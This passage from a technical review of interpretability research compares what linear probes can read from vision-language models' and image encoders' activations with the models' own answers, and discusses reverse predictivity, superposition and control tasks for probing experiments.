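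| Encoder | Consistency within one kind | Consistency between kinds | Comparisons between kinds above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 0.45–0.59 | at most 0.05 where above baseline | 4 of 12 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 | 12 of 12 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 | 12 of 12 |

Across all 46 encoders, every test within one kind of picture scored above the baseline, but only 46.9 per cent of tests between kinds did. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. The encoder has one direction for adding a finger and another for adding a dot, and the two may be unrelated.

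The perfect score within kinds is less impressive than it sounds, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the two class means however the images are paired. Some consistency is therefore likely whenever those means are clearly apart. Comparing between kinds is a stricter test, but a score above baseline can still mean a weak resemblance. CLIP's highest value, 0.29, corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, and its lowest to 85 degrees.

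Concepts whose visual cues are similar across settings did much better. The change from dog to horse was consistent in 99.3 per cent of comparisons between styles such as photographs and sketches, and the change from young to old was consistent in 94.6 per cent of comparisons between faces and hands. For number, encoders with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds, and in those encoders a direction from one kind worked better as a classifier on another. Differences in size or training could explain this, as they could the link between additivity and accuracy.

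In the last layer of the driving models, the direction from one pedestrian to two resembles the direction from one barrel to two more than it resembles the directions for other concepts. This resemblance may come from the word "two" rather than from a more general representation of number, because Theodoridis and colleagues compared the directions at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write "two" in both cases. The comparison doesn't show whether the image encoder has a common direction for two pedestrians and two barrels.

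## When a linear classifier beats the model's own answer

In the driving study, the probes learned from labelled pictures, while the models answered the same questions without such training. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from the labels rather than from information the models failed to use. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav avoided this problem in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) by choosing a task in which the labelled examples are part of the question.

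### Twelve examples and a query

A Bongard problem shows two sets of pictures that differ by an unstated rule, and the solver has to infer the rule to decide which set a new picture belongs to. Vompa and colleagues used problems with six pictures that follow the rule, six that don't, and one query picture, so guessing is right half the time. In the dataset Bongard OpenWorld, the rules describe objects, scenes or actions, such as a dog wearing a sweater. In Bongard HOI (human-object interaction), the rules describe what a person is doing with an object, such as jumping on a motorcycle.

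The linear classifier works on the output of the VLM's image encoder. It averages each picture's patch vectors and scales the result to length one. It then averages the six vectors that follow the rule into a centroid c_P and the other six into a centroid c_N, and assigns the query v_Q to the centroid with the higher cosine similarity. The query follows the rule, according to the classifier, if

v_Q · (c_P/‖c_P‖ − c_N/‖c_N‖) > 0.

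The weights are thus the difference between two means, each scaled to length one. Vompa and colleagues call this classifier's accuracy the linear separability ceiling. A high ceiling is some evidence of linear structure, because it means that a direction estimated from twelve pictures can be used to classify a thirteenth.

The classifier's weights change with every problem, so a VLM cannot store them. To reproduce the classifier's output, it would have to multiply one picture's activations by another's, which attention layers can do but a fixed linear map cannot. A VLM that scores below the ceiling therefore has embeddings that separate the two sets, but it does not compare those embeddings well.

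### Phi and seven other models

Phi-3.5-vision, a Microsoft model with 4.2 billion parameters, scored well below the classifier when it answered directly. On OpenWorld, the classifier solved 84.0 per cent of the problems and Phi solved 59.0 per cent. Phi's score rose to 80.6 per cent when it first wrote out the rule and its reasoning. On HOI, the classifier solved 71.9 per cent, while Phi solved 52.1 per cent directly and 59.9 per cent with written reasoning. Written reasoning closed most of the gap on OpenWorld but less than half of it on HOI.

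These figures come from interleaved prompts, which place each set of pictures next to the sentence describing it. When all the instructions came first and the pictures last, Phi's direct answers on OpenWorld improved from 59.0 to 79.4 per cent. The embeddings were the same, so much of Phi's shortfall on OpenWorld came from the layout of the prompt.

Vompa and colleagues also applied the classifier to the last layer of Phi's language model, again averaging over each picture's positions. With interleaved prompts, the classifier scored 76.4 per cent on OpenWorld and 60.5 per cent on HOI. The language model had made the two sets harder to separate, but the classifier still beat Phi's direct answers.

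The table gives the results of all eight models with interleaved prompts, in per cent. People score about 91 per cent on both datasets.

| Model | OpenWorld: ceiling | Direct | After reasoning | HOI: ceiling | Direct | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 | 84.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 71.9 | 52.1 | 59.9 |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0 | 72.4 | 83.8 | 62.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemma3 4B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
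| Gemma3 27B | 88.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| InternVL3 14B | 70.2 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3 78B | 75.6 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 66.1 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.5 |

Vompa and colleagues conclude that an "alignment gap" between what models represent and what they answer is pervasive. But they count a gap whenever a model is not significantly more accurate than the classifier, so they count ties as gaps. They tried eight prompt formats. With the best format for each model, six of the eight models beat their classifier on OpenWorld and four did on HOI. Choosing the best format on the test problems slightly inflates the models' scores, but only Phi and the small Gemma stayed below the classifier on both datasets, and Gemma's scores improved considerably with newer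 versions of the software.

### Two ways to beat the classifier

A model can beat the classifier at the encoder by making the pictures easier to separate in later layers. Pixtral is the only example. When the pictures came at the end of the prompt, the classifier's accuracy on OpenWorld rose from 76.0 per cent at the encoder to 88.0 per cent at the last layer, and Pixtral's own answers reached 84.2 per cent after reasoning.

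In Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.8 to 74.8 per cent between the same two places, yet the model answered 93.6 per cent of the problems correctly. Vompa and colleagues infer that the model applies a non-linear decision to the image activations. This is plausible, but the image positions of the last layer are a poor place to test it, because the model may have stopped using them much earlier, as LLaVA-NeXT seems to have done.

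Vompa and colleagues also tested whether the last-layer classifier and the model tended to be right on the same problems. In 29 of 128 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the two tended to be right on different problems, which they interpret as the model guessing against its own representation. A bias towards one answer could produce the same result. If the model nearly always answers "follows the rule" and the classifier usually gives the opposite answer, they will tend to be right on different problems. Some last-layer classifiers for Gemma scored exactly 50 per cent, the score a classifier would get by always giving the same answer, and still showed a significant relationship with the model's answers.

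Postfix tuning provides better evidence that Phi had failed to use its image activations. Vompa and colleagues added a fixed instruction and 100 trainable vectors after the prompt and changed nothing else. Because these came after the images, they could not affect the image activations, yet Phi's accuracy on OpenWorld rose from 59.0 to 94.2 per cent, ten points above the ceiling. On HOI, its accuracy reached only 63.2 per cent, and it beat the classifier there only after training changed Phi's weights.

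### Training the model to compare pictures

The training method that Vompa and colleagues propose combines the usual loss for predicting the answer text with a second loss on the last layer's image activations:

L = w_n · L_text + w_c · L_sim, with L_sim = −log σ((s_right − s_wrong) / 0.07).

Here s_right is the cosine similarity between the query and the centroid of its true set, and s_wrong is its similarity to the other centroid. If these are 0.80 and 0.73, their difference divided by 0.07 is 1, and σ(1) gives the true set a probability of about 0.73. Training raises this probability by moving the query towards its true set. The weight w_c fades to zero by the end of training so that the text loss determines the final updates.

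The table compares this combined loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the text loss alone, for interleaved prompts.

| Model and dataset | Answers: before | Ordinary | Combined | Last-layer classifier: before | Ordinary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, OpenWorld | 59.0 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 93.8 |
| Phi, HOI | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 60.5 | 63.6 | 82.0 |
| Pixtral, OpenWorld | 72.4 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 96.2 |
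| Pixtral, HOI | 57.8 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 77.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain in answer accuracy, while the second loss mainly changed the geometry of the representations. On OpenWorld, ordinary fine-tuning raised Phi's accuracy by 33 points even though the last layer became slightly less linearly separable, so a model can learn to solve these problems without its last layer becoming more separable.

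Its best result in favour of linear structure came from Winoground, a test with captions that use the same words in a different order. After training on HOI, Pixtral chose the right caption in 54.8 per cent of cases with the combined loss and 43.5 per cent with the ordinary loss. But it chose the right picture for a caption less often with the combined loss, in 12.3 per cent of cases against 24.8. Training on HOI also made Phi less accurate on A-OKVQA, a set of general questions that require everyday knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent to 64.7 with the ordinary loss and to 55.7 with the combined loss.

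### A baseline, not an upper bound

The name "ceiling" is misleading, because Phi exceeded this score by 11 points after training, with almost the same embeddings. The score isn't the maximum for linear classifiers either, since many flat boundaries separate twelve points and the centroids give only one of them. Averaging over patches loses the layout, which may also be why the score is lower for HOI's rules about actions. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, a classifier that compares CLIP's image and text embeddings scored 46.2 per cent and Phi scored 87.4, presumably because many answers depend on knowledge that is not in the picture.

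The linear classifier's score is more useful as a baseline. A model that scores below it is leaving readable information unused, but scoring above it doesn't rule this out.

On Bongard problems, the classifier and the model see the same twelve labels, but in most other comparisons the classifier has the advantage of extra labelled examples. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise dog breeds and bird species. For LLaVA-1.5, probes on the image encoder averaged 92.1 per cent, while the model's written answers averaged 27.3 per cent. The probes had learned from labelled photographs which name goes with which appearance. Only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds, so the model may never have learned to match the breeds' names to their appearance. On questions about the relative position of objects, however, the written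 answers were more accurate than the encoder probes. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to weak encoders, but their probes also used averages over patches, which may have lost information about position.

### The slope of a dotted surface

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, tested a continuous quantity. Their pictures show two flat surfaces covered in polka dots that meet in a fold, either a ridge pointing towards the viewer or a valley pointing away. Only the distortion of the dots reveals the slope. The optical slant σ corresponds directly to this distortion, but the models had to report the physical slant, which also depends on the field of view F:

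physical slant = s · σ − F/4, with s = +1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley.

When the optical slant is 40 degrees and the field of view is 60 degrees, the physical slant is 25 degrees for a ridge and −55 degrees for a valley.

Linear regressions on the averaged image vectors that enter the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B predicted optical slant with an R² of 0.988 and physical slant with an R² of 0.828. A linear probe distinguished ridges from valleys with 96 per cent accuracy. But the model itself gave only three different answers to 400 pictures. Twelve other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also tended to answer with a few fixed angles. None of the twelve had an R² above 0.16, and they got the direction of the fold right 46 to 58 per cent of the time.

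The 0.988 is for optical slant, which the models were not asked to estimate, so it should not be compared with their answers. Even 0.828 is less impressive than it looks. Valleys have negative slants and ridges positive ones, so most of the variance comes from the direction of the fold. For the range of slants in this experiment, guessing the average slant for each direction would give an R² of about 0.93. The formula multiplies σ by s, which may be why a linear readout does poorly. The clearest sign of unused information is therefore the direction of the fold, which the models' answers hardly reflected even though the probe read it almost perfectly.

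Labels matter here too, because the readout for physical slant was trained on 2,000 labelled pictures, while the models' prompts contained at most four examples. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on labelled pictures, its average error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, well below the linear readout's 14.5. The image vectors therefore supported much better estimates than a linear regression could extract. Removing any one of the language model's 576 attention heads did not stop the untuned model from repeating the angles it gave most often, so no single head appears to be responsible.

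### Answers that survive blurring

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar comparison without a labelled answer. Zhang blurred the part of a picture that a question was about and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Across six VLMs and three sets of questions, the divergence was below 0.05 in 40 to 97 per cent of cases. For 83 pictures with divergence this low in Qwen3-VL, linear probes on the models' own encoders distinguished the blurred version from the original with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the models' top answer changed for only 2 to 11 per cent.

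Zhang subtracts the rate at which a model's answers change from the probe's accuracy at detecting blur, and reports a gap of at least 0.65 in every model. The gap has no clear meaning, because the probe would score 50 per cent by chance, and a model's answer need not change whenever blur is detectable. For example, a blurred spoon may still look like a spoon. The way the pictures were selected also guaranteed that Qwen3-VL's answers would rarely change, although it did not guarantee this for the other five models.

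The model's answer is often correct when blurring the image does not change it. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5 per cent of the fifth of questions least affected by blurring and on none of the fifth most affected. On MMVP, which tests basic visual properties, the most affected fifth had the higher error rate, at 25 per cent compared with 15 per cent for the least affected. The experiment shows that the encoder's output reflects changes in the image that the model's answer does not, but not that this output contained the right answer when the model was wrong.

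### Workers near excavators

Construction-site pictures allow a more direct test, because moving one person changes the right answer. Zhou (2026, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*) made 355 pairs of pictures by pasting the same worker near an excavator and far from it in the same scene. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. Qwen answered HAZARD for 85 per cent of the near pictures and 76 per cent of the far ones, and InternVL answered HAZARD for every picture.

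Linear probes separated near pictures from far ones much better than the models' own answers did. Zhou measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen near picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one. Chance is 0.5, and the measure does not depend on the model's threshold between HAZARD and SAFE. For Qwen, the probe reached 0.82 and the model's own score for HAZARD relative to SAFE reached 0.68. For InternVL, the figures were 0.91 and 0.63.

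To find out what the answers depend on, Zhou also removed the worker from each scene. The table gives the average of the HAZARD score minus the SAFE score, so a positive value favours HAZARD.

| Model | No worker | Worker far away | Worker near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.79 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.77 | 8.03 | 9.06 |

In Qwen, adding a distant worker raised the score by 1.48, and moving the same worker next to the machine raised it by only another 0.62. The models respond to distance, but a worker's presence affects the score two to three times as much. InternVL favoured HAZARD even with nobody in the picture. In the driving study's terms, these are mostly cognitive failures, and a better image encoder would probably not fix them.

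Interventions inside Qwen were less conclusive. Swapping the late-layer activations at the final prompt position between the near and far pictures reversed the difference in scores, but this was almost certain to happen because the model answers from that position. Removing the eight attention heads most associated with the relation shrank the difference by only about 11 per cent. Steering against a direction that distinguished false alarms from correct SAFE answers had almost no effect.

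Steering did help Qwen when Zhou pushed its activations towards SAFE only for pictures in which the relation probe classified the worker as far away. At the highest strength, Qwen answered SAFE for 57.5 per cent of the far pictures and HAZARD for 77.5 per cent of the near ones. With the same detection rate for near pictures, simply raising the score required for a HAZARD answer cleared only 35.5 per cent of the far ones. The steering changed none of InternVL's answers at any tested strength. Because the probe's output determined when to steer, Qwen's improvement shows that this output can be used to correct the model from outside, but not that the model itself uses the probe's direction.

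The probe also failed outside the edited pictures. Its AUROC was 0.521, close to chance, on 140 ordinary site photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius. The photographs differ from the training pictures in several ways, including the number of workers, the viewpoint and the definition of danger. The probe may have learned how the position of one pasted figure affects the activations, and the models may have no comparable direction for a worker in danger on a real site.

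## Does a successful probe show a linear representation?

Zhou's probe clearly failed on ordinary site photographs, but a successful probe is harder to interpret, because it can be accurate on new pictures even when the concept has little to do with how the model arranges its activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why, proposes three further tests and applies them to several image encoders. Most of the results are for DINOv3, which is not a VLM because it learned from images without captions, but some are for CLIP's image encoder.

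### Probing a random network

In an untrained network, each entry of the activation vector is a random function of the image. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them the sum can approximate almost any smooth target, much as a sum of enough sine waves can approximate almost any curve. The probe can therefore predict a concept by combining functions that have no particular connection to it.

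Let ψ_ω(x) be one entry of the activation for picture x, where ω stands for the random weights that produce it. Assume that the target z is a weighted average over all possible entries,

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

for some function β. An actual network supplies d random draws ω₁, …, ω_d, and a probe can approximate the average by

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ω_i) ψ_ω_i(x).

This is a linear function of the activation. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of entries, K is the largest possible size of an entry, and R² is the mean square of β. With ten times as many entries, the bound is a tenth as large.

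The argument applies to networks that are wide enough, and for a concept such as "dog" R may be very large. It also shows only that good weights exist, not that training a probe on a limited number of labelled pictures will find them. Experiments are needed to determine how much the argument matters for encoders with several hundred or a thousand dimensions.

### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with a much stronger kind of linear structure. They call an encoder f a linear world model of a set of factors, such as the positions of the objects in a scene, if

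f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x), with E‖ε‖² ≤ σ² ‖W‖².

Here z̃ contains the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated and to have a variance of one. The columns of W are their directions, μ is a constant, and ε is the rest of the activation, which is uncorrelated with the factors. The variance that the factors contribute is ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W, so σ² limits the ratio of other variance to factor variance. With σ² = 0.25, the factors account for at least 80 per cent of the total variance. The definition has no fixed cutoff, so being a linear world model is a matter of degree.

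A probe can be perfectly accurate even when the encoder falls far short of this standard. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and two of them are the factors. A probe can read both factors exactly by ignoring the other 98 entries, yet the factors account for only 2 per cent of the variance.

### Three tests

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations, and its fit is the forward R². Reverse predictivity measures the opposite regression, from the factors to the activations:

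R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where W and μ are the best-fitting values. In the example with 100 entries, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.02.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) developed the measure in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare vision models with recordings from macaque brains. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' features. Comparisons between brains did not show this asymmetry.

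A low reverse R² may simply mean that there are few factors. A linear function of r independent factors can vary along at most r directions, so it cannot explain more variance than the r most variable directions contain. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the activation's principal components, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing R²_rev by C_r gives the share of the ceiling that the factors reach.

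Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components depend on the factors, however much variance each component has. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the top r components, scale each to a variance of one and compute the reverse R² again. The result is an average,

SC = (1/r) Σ R²(component i predicted from z), for i = 1 to r.

For the transfer test, they train a probe on pictures in one visual style, A, and apply its weights to the same kind of scene in another style, B:

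ẑ = w_A · (f_B(x) − mean of f_B).

They then correlate ẑ with the true factor. A linear world model with a small σ² should score close to the maximum on all three tests. High scores are therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence of such a model.

### A simulation with two known factors

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a small non-linear network. They left some copies of the network untrained and trained others to output the two factors through a linear readout, some with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and some without. The table gives the results for a network 1,024 units wide.

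| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | close to 1 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | close to 1 |

The untrained network already had a forward R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100, as expected from the random-features argument. Weight decay caused the difference between the two trained networks. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes training towards activations that vary a lot along the factor directions.

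Spectral concentration worked less well here. In untrained networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, so a wide random network can have leading components that are largely linear in the factors.

### Positions in cartoon scenes

For the encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Twelve numbers give the objects' positions. The researchers rendered 10,000 scenes in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style.

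A linear probe predicted the positions from the 768-dimensional summary vector of DINOv3-B with a forward R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. With patch averages instead of the summary vector, the forward R² was 0.82 and the reverse R² was 0.28. A linear probe can thus predict the positions well, even though they account for less than a third of the variance in either representation.

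The next table covers more encoders, with the strength of the regression penalty tuned separately for each network. The first number in each cell is for the pretrained encoder and the second is for an untrained copy. The last row gives results for the same regressions on the pixels of the scene images, shrunk to 32 by 32.

| Input to the probe | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
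|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | – | – |

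Kutluozen and colleagues place the pretrained encoders between a random feature map and a linear world model. The comparison with untrained copies supports this, but the results from raw pixels complicate it. Pixels give a better forward prediction than any of the encoders, presumably because each object looks much the same in every scene and stays in its own lane, so a weighted sum of pixels can track it. The pixels' reverse R² is about the same as that of CLIP and DINOv3-L, and their share of the ceiling is higher than that of all four encoders in the table. A reverse R² far above an untrained network's is therefore weak evidence that training organised the activations around position, because an untrained transformer may just make positions harder to recover linearly than they are in the original image.

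Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer test as the strongest sign of learned structure. With DINOv3-B's patch averages, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, while the untrained copy's fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the pretrained encoder's lead stayed at about 0.4. The absolute loss was still large. With the summary vector, predictions explained only 16 per cent of the variance when transferred in one direction between styles and 31 per cent in the other, even after rescaling to fit the new style. For CLIP, the only encoder in the table trained on captions, pretraining brought almost no benefit on this test (0.34 against 0.31).

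### Other pictures and other factors

Photographs gave similar reverse scores. On 20,000 CelebA portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, CLIP had a reverse R² of 0.192 and DINOv3-B's summary vector had 0.170. CLIP's ceiling was also higher, so both encoders reached the same fraction of their ceilings, 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untrained copies. By this measure, training on captions did not make the attributes more dominant. The forward R² was about 0.4 for both encoders, so the attributes were much harder to read than the positions in the cartoon scenes.

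The comparison can reverse on simpler images, such as those in 3D Shapes, which are renders of a single object against a plain background. DINOv3-B and its untrained copy both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the pretrained encoder, 0.67 for the untrained one, and 0.84 for raw pixels. The factors determine most of what changes between these images, so an encoder that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything.

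The result also depends on how the researcher codes the factors. Kutluozen and colleagues normally coded cyclic factors by their sine and cosine and left out categories such as shape. When they instead coded every factor as a single number, DINOv3-B's deficit of 0.56 on 3D Shapes became a lead of 0.08. The gap changed sign under a different coding in two of the six combinations of encoder and dataset. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against using reverse predictivity to rank encoders.

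### Three sizes of DINOv3

Within the DINOv3 family, probes did better on the larger encoders, but less of those encoders' variance aligned with the positions. From DINOv3-S to DINOv3-L, the forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169 and the share of the ceiling fell from 0.38 to 0.26. The correlation in the other style hardly changed.

The reverse R² can fall as encoders get larger even if they represent position just as linearly. If an encoder keeps the same position directions but adds information about texture or lighting, the reverse R² drops while the probe works exactly as before. A larger general-purpose encoder probably represents more properties that the twelve positions do not cover.

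Forward R² also rises with width in untrained copies of the encoders, so better probes on larger models can partly reflect width rather than training. The three encoders have 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, and their untrained copies score 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74. The advantage of the pretrained encoder over its untrained copy shrinks from about 0.41 to 0.17, partly because the pretrained scores have little room left to rise. Three encoders on one artificial dataset are too few to establish a trend.

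### Is dominant variance a fair demand?

The linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, requires a concept to have a direction, but that direction need not account for much of the variance. If an encoder had a thousand equally strong, uncorrelated concepts, each would account for 0.1% of the variance, and all of them could still be perfectly linear.

Rare concepts score even lower on variance-based tests. A yes-or-no concept with a direction of length L contributes a variance of L² p(1 − p), where p is the share of pictures that contain it. At p = 0.01 this is about 25 times less than at p = 0.5. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests undervalue sparse concepts, concepts in superposition and those on directions with low variance. The tests also give low scores to factors that an encoder represents faithfully along a curve. For example, an encoder may represent hue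 as a circle, which is not a linear function of hue measured as a single number from 0 to 1.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give direct evidence that a model can rely on a direction with little variance. They trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The measure was again a regression from the feature to the activations.

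When Lampinen and colleagues steered one of these networks with a difference of means for each feature, they could reverse its output for either feature without changing its output for the other, except at extreme strengths. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations because its two values lay closer together. Its low variance reflected how hard it was to compute and when the network had learned it, not how much the output depended on it. The network without weight decay in the two-factor simulation is a milder example, since its output gave both factors perfectly although its reverse R² was 0.78.

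It is fair to require that the probed factors explain most of the variance when the claim is a stronger one, such as that a model organises its representation of a scene around those few factors. Kutluozen and colleagues do not expect general-purpose encoders to meet this requirement, and they treat their definition as one end of a scale. They argue that the variance a probe ignores still matters because it may affect behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. They predict that steering directions from encoders that fail the tests will work on familiar data and become less reliable elsewhere, but they have not tested this. The ordinary linear representation hypothesis does not require dominant variance, so a reverse R² of 0.18 is not evidence against a position direction. The transfer results are more damaging, since a direction that represents position in general should also work when the drawing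 style changes.

### A linear code that defeats a linear probe

Probes can also fail on representations that are linear. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied how this happens under superposition. As an example, take three concepts with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, at most two of them above zero, and give them the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1). The activation is then

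h = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃).

Suppose a probe must detect whether z₁ exceeds 0.5, and that in its training data concept 2 appears with concept 1 or with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. The rule "the first entry is above 0.5" is always right on these data, because the first entry equals z₁ when concept 3 is absent and is never positive when concept 1 is absent. But if z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.8 occur together, the activation is (0.1, −0.8), and the probe misses concept 1 because 0.1 is below 0.5.

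No other linear probe can label every combination correctly. The activations (0.6, 1) and (−0.4, −1) both have z₁ = 0.6, but the point halfway between them, (0.1, 0), has z₁ = 0.1, so a linear probe that labels the first two correctly mislabels the third. Even so, z₁ can still be recovered from the activations. In (0.1, −0.8), for example, the negative second entry shows that concept 3 is active, and the only code with at most two active concepts that produces this activation is z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.8. The activations are perfectly additive, but the three concept directions lie in a plane, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another.

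The problem can occur at realistic sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate from known bounds that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a non-linear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which falls between the two. These figures omit constant factors, so they show only roughly how large the gap is. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a constant and an activation function to the probe does not help much.

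In experiments on artificial data with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached 83 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a few directions that together reproduce each activation, reached 92 per cent with directions it had learned from the data. When given the true directions, it reached about 97 per cent, even with 10,000 concepts, but with that many it could no longer learn the directions well itself and did worse than the probes.

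On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent across eight text-classification tasks, and linear probes averaged 95.6 per cent. None of these tasks held out combinations of concepts, so they do not test the failure in the example. That failure remains a real possibility for VLMs, but these experiments do not show how often it happens in them.

### Controls for a probing experiment

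A control task measures how well a probe could do by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on a language model to identify parts of speech, then trained the same probes on random labels. Each word kept its random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed by memorising each word's label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random label per word | Difference |
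|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by recognising words. They recommend reporting selectivity along with accuracy. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which each word is assigned a random label.

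Studies of VLMs often use a weaker version. Chandhok and colleagues shuffled their picture labels at random. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that probes averaged 48 to 49 per cent accuracy on random labels, while probes that detected whether a VLM had received the real image peaked at 99 per cent or higher. But if every picture has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new pictures, so accuracy near chance is almost guaranteed.

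A better control uses labels that a probe could predict from a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models by giving all activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label. With images, one could give all those with the same background the same random label.

Testing the random-features argument requires an untrained network with the same architecture, because a control task changes only the labels. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) traces this baseline to reservoir computing, which leaves a network's random weights untrained and trains only the readout. It also cites earlier work in which untrained networks outperformed many trained ones at tasks such as identifying the words in a sentence.

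The baseline needs as much care as the main experiment. With a fixed regression penalty, the untrained DINOv3-B had a forward R² of 0.33 on the cartoon scenes, and tuning the penalty raised it to 0.66. Untrained activations have 14 to 29 times less total variance than pretrained ones, so the same penalty restricts their probes much more.

Comparing a probe with a probe on an untrained network can show that training mattered, but not which part of it. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave VLMs computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, without the picture, and trained linear probes to count the shapes. These probes did much better than probes on a randomly initialised language model, but only about as well as probes on the text-only models from which the VLMs were built. Training on images had therefore added little or nothing to this ability.

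Testing a probe on held-out conditions is a more demanding check, because there is no reason to expect a probe on random features to stay accurate outside the range of its training data. These conditions can be new styles, unseen combinations of concepts or values outside the training range. In an earlier set of cartoon faces, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on part of the range of face sizes and tested them on the rest. The R² was 0.96 for DINOv3-B and 0.20 for its untrained copy. For skin hue, both had an R² below zero. The same encoder can therefore pass for one factor and fail for another, so each concept needs its own held-out test.

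## Linear-probe accuracy of CLIP models as they scale

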